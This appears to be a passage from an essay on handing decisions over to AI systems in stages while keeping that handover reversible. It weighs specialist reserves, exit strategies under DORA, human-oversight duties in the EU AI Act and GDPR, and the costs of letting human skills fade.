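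A manager can find out how independent two systems are by running both on old files before she buys the second. She should also ask what would make both fail at once. A second system is a good fallback if one supplier goes bankrupt, but it doesn't help if both run on the same company's servers and those servers go down.

### Handing over in stages

The service can hand over decisions gradually, so that it has fewer to take back if it might need to. It could start by letting the system decide the 8,000 routine files while specialists keep the 2,000 complex ones. In the earlier example, this reduces errors to 480 a year, fewer than under full delegation. Where a gradual handover does lead to more errors, the number is easy to calculate. For example, leaving a random half of the files with specialists for another six months leads to 75 additional errors.

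Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a task requires less trust when its result is easier to verify. People can delegate a mathematical proof to a system they don't trust, because they can check the proof. Open-ended research needs either a highly trusted system or expensive supervision. A screening service that learns its outcomes within a month could therefore move through the stages faster than one that waits two years. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that people can check the work at fixed points when conditions are stable, but should step in as problems arise when uncertainty is high.

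Before each stage, the manager should write down which results would make her reverse or halt the handover, because afterwards she will find it easy to explain away a bad figure. She might return the routine files to specialists if a test on old files confirms that the system's error rate has passed 8%. She might halt any further handover if fewer than three specialists pass the latest test of unaided performance. These responses should take effect automatically when their conditions are met, unless a named person overrules them in writing, so that someone is accountable for the exception.

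These safeguards don't help if nobody can take the files back. Once the system decides the routine files, the service needs only one specialist, but replacing the other four would take nine months. The manager should keep all five until she has seen both the fast and the slow effects of the handover. She can tell an 8% error rate from a 5% one in less than six weeks, but the specialists' skill may take a year or more to fade. Keeping the four spare specialists for that year costs $400,000, at $100,000 each. This is the most expensive part of a staged handover and probably the first that a finance department would cut.

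In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as its trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it would rather avoid doing so for now.

This is a sensible distinction, but it is hard to apply because power granted on revocable terms can become irrevocable in practice. The screening service could reserve the right to switch its system off at a day's notice and still be unable to do so, because nobody else can decide 40 files a day. A developer or customer that wants to keep the power it grants revocable has to check whether people could still take over, as well as what the contract allows. Anthropic's statement is also a declaration of intent by a company that sells these systems, and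 it doesn't specify how much trust is enough.

### Changing how people respond to a better machine

Another approach is to change how quickly people come to rely on a system. Huang and Vishnoi examine three ways to do this in their model, where a person delegates more whenever the AI outperforms her and less whenever it does worse.

Making people cut back on delegating faster when the AI does worse helps only those who are already better than it. Someone who is worse than the AI never sees the evidence that would make her cut back. The person who began with a skill of 0.4 and delegated 30% of her tasks would still lose nearly all her skill. The screening service is in the same position, because its system beats the specialists every year.

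A penalty on delegation is more powerful. Suppose the person counts an extra loss each time she uses the AI, perhaps because her employer makes her fill in a form. The AI's expected loss is 0.25 and hers is 0.36, so a penalty of 0.11 makes the two look equal to her. This moves the model's balance point to a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of 0.43. She starts at 0.30, which is below the new boundary, so she now recovers.

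Huang and Vishnoi also consider a teacher who marks AI-written work more harshly when he detects it. With the same AI, he would have to detect 44% of that work to match the effect of a 0.11 charge. That is a high detection rate for a teacher, and the method makes little sense for a service that openly chose to use AI.

A charge works for the learner because she can eventually overtake the AI, but the specialists have practised for years and probably can't. For the comparison to favour them, the managers would have to treat the system's 5% error rate as more than 8%, and so give up its whole advantage. A smaller charge would only slow the handover. A reserve therefore suits the service better. It fixes the specialists' share of the work in advance, so they keep it however accurate the system becomes.

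### Being able to leave a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for technology services they buy for critical or important functions. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure or a decline in its service. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house, and test and review its plans. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period.

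Similar terms could help the screening service. If the supplier had to keep the system running for nine months after either side ended the contract, the service could train a new team before losing the system and avoid the backlog of 6,000 files. Rebuilding the team would still cost $900,000. A bankrupt supplier might not keep the system running, so the service would also need a fallback it could use without notice.

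An exit plan can easily go out of date. It might list the service's own staff as the alternative for years after they have left, and a manager who reads it only once a year might not notice. The Finnish accountants would not have discovered their missing function by discussing a plan. A better test would be to send a rival supplier 1,000 old files and time how long it takes to return usable answers.

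DORA helps with cost pressure because every bank must pay for an exit plan, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. If a screening firm chose to pay for one on its own, competitors that didn't could undercut it.

### Laws that require human oversight

Some laws try to prevent excessive reliance by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it.

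These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products on 2 August 2028. The stand-alone rules had been due to start on 2 August 2026. FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties for stand-alone systems, such as systems that score credit or screen job applicants.

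Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

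In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect. The policies then do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Banning fully automated decisions also gives an agency an incentive to add a person who signs whatever the system recommends.

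The evidence on bail judges and automated aids supports much of this. A duty to stay alert to automation bias relies on the vigilance that the bias weakens. The right to stop a system also does not provide the means to replace it.

Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. If the review took six months and the system was as good as it seemed, the screening service would make 150 more errors while it waited. The delay could still be worthwhile, because stopping one bad system might prevent many more errors.

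Defenders of oversight laws can reply that people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, a technical fault gave child-welfare workers some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about each family, which may explain why they did better than people who see little beyond the machine's answer. So it is too strong to say that people in general can't oversee machines, and an agency needs to find out whether its own staff can.

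Courts can also stop organisations from avoiding the rules by adding a human who decides in name only. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a bank employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22.

The best argument for a legal duty may be that, like DORA, it binds every competitor. This argument supports requiring results rather than a person's presence. A regulator could require each screening service to show every year that its reviewers catch a set share of planted errors and that its specialists can still decide 420 files without the system. The unaided test would take about 53 days of specialists' time and cost about $21,000, or about $2 a file.

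Services would then prepare for the test, as schools do for exams, and might train two people to pass it while neglecting everything else. An inspector could reduce this by choosing the files and the staff without warning, though that would make the test more disruptive and expensive. The public would still learn more from an imperfect test than from a signature on every decision.

### Skills worth letting go

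Safeguards can also preserve a skill after specialists have stopped needing it often enough to justify the extra errors. Suppose the system is unavailable for an average of five working days a year, and specialists decide 200 files without it. Keeping their error rate at 8% instead of 14% prevents 12 errors in those files, but the reserve adds 30, so keeping it means 18 more people a year get a wrong answer.

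As the system improves, keeping specialists in practice adds more errors. If the system's error rate fell from 5% to 2%, a reserve of 1,000 files would add 60 errors a year, which would be justified only if specialists had to decide 1,000 files a year without the system. The service could instead have specialists decide first but let the system's answer stand. This would add no errors, but the service would still have to pay them $50,000 a year. At some point, that money could do more good if spent on appeals or a second system.

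The case for letting staff lose the skill of deciding files by hand is strongest when the work can wait or a replacement system is readily available. If a rival supplier could take over within a week, and a week's delay harmed nobody, the service would have little use for five people who could decide every file by hand. It might keep one person who can investigate a wrong scan and explain a refusal, and stop training anyone to work quickly through routine files. It would also need someone who can measure the system's errors, so that it knows when to switch suppliers.

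The main objection is that giving up a skill is much harder to undo than keeping it for another year. The estimate of five days' outage a year might come from a short record, and one long outage could show that it was far too low. A service could guard against this by first giving up the skill in only part of its work, and by keeping written procedures and the names of people it could rehire.

A service that stops maintaining a skill may also be relying on other services to keep it. It can realistically rehire specialists only while somebody still employs and trains them, and if every service made the same sensible choice, there would soon be nobody to hire. Ten services could instead share a team of five, at $50,000 a year each, ready to take over for any one of them. The team would be far too small if all ten used the same system and lost it on the same day.
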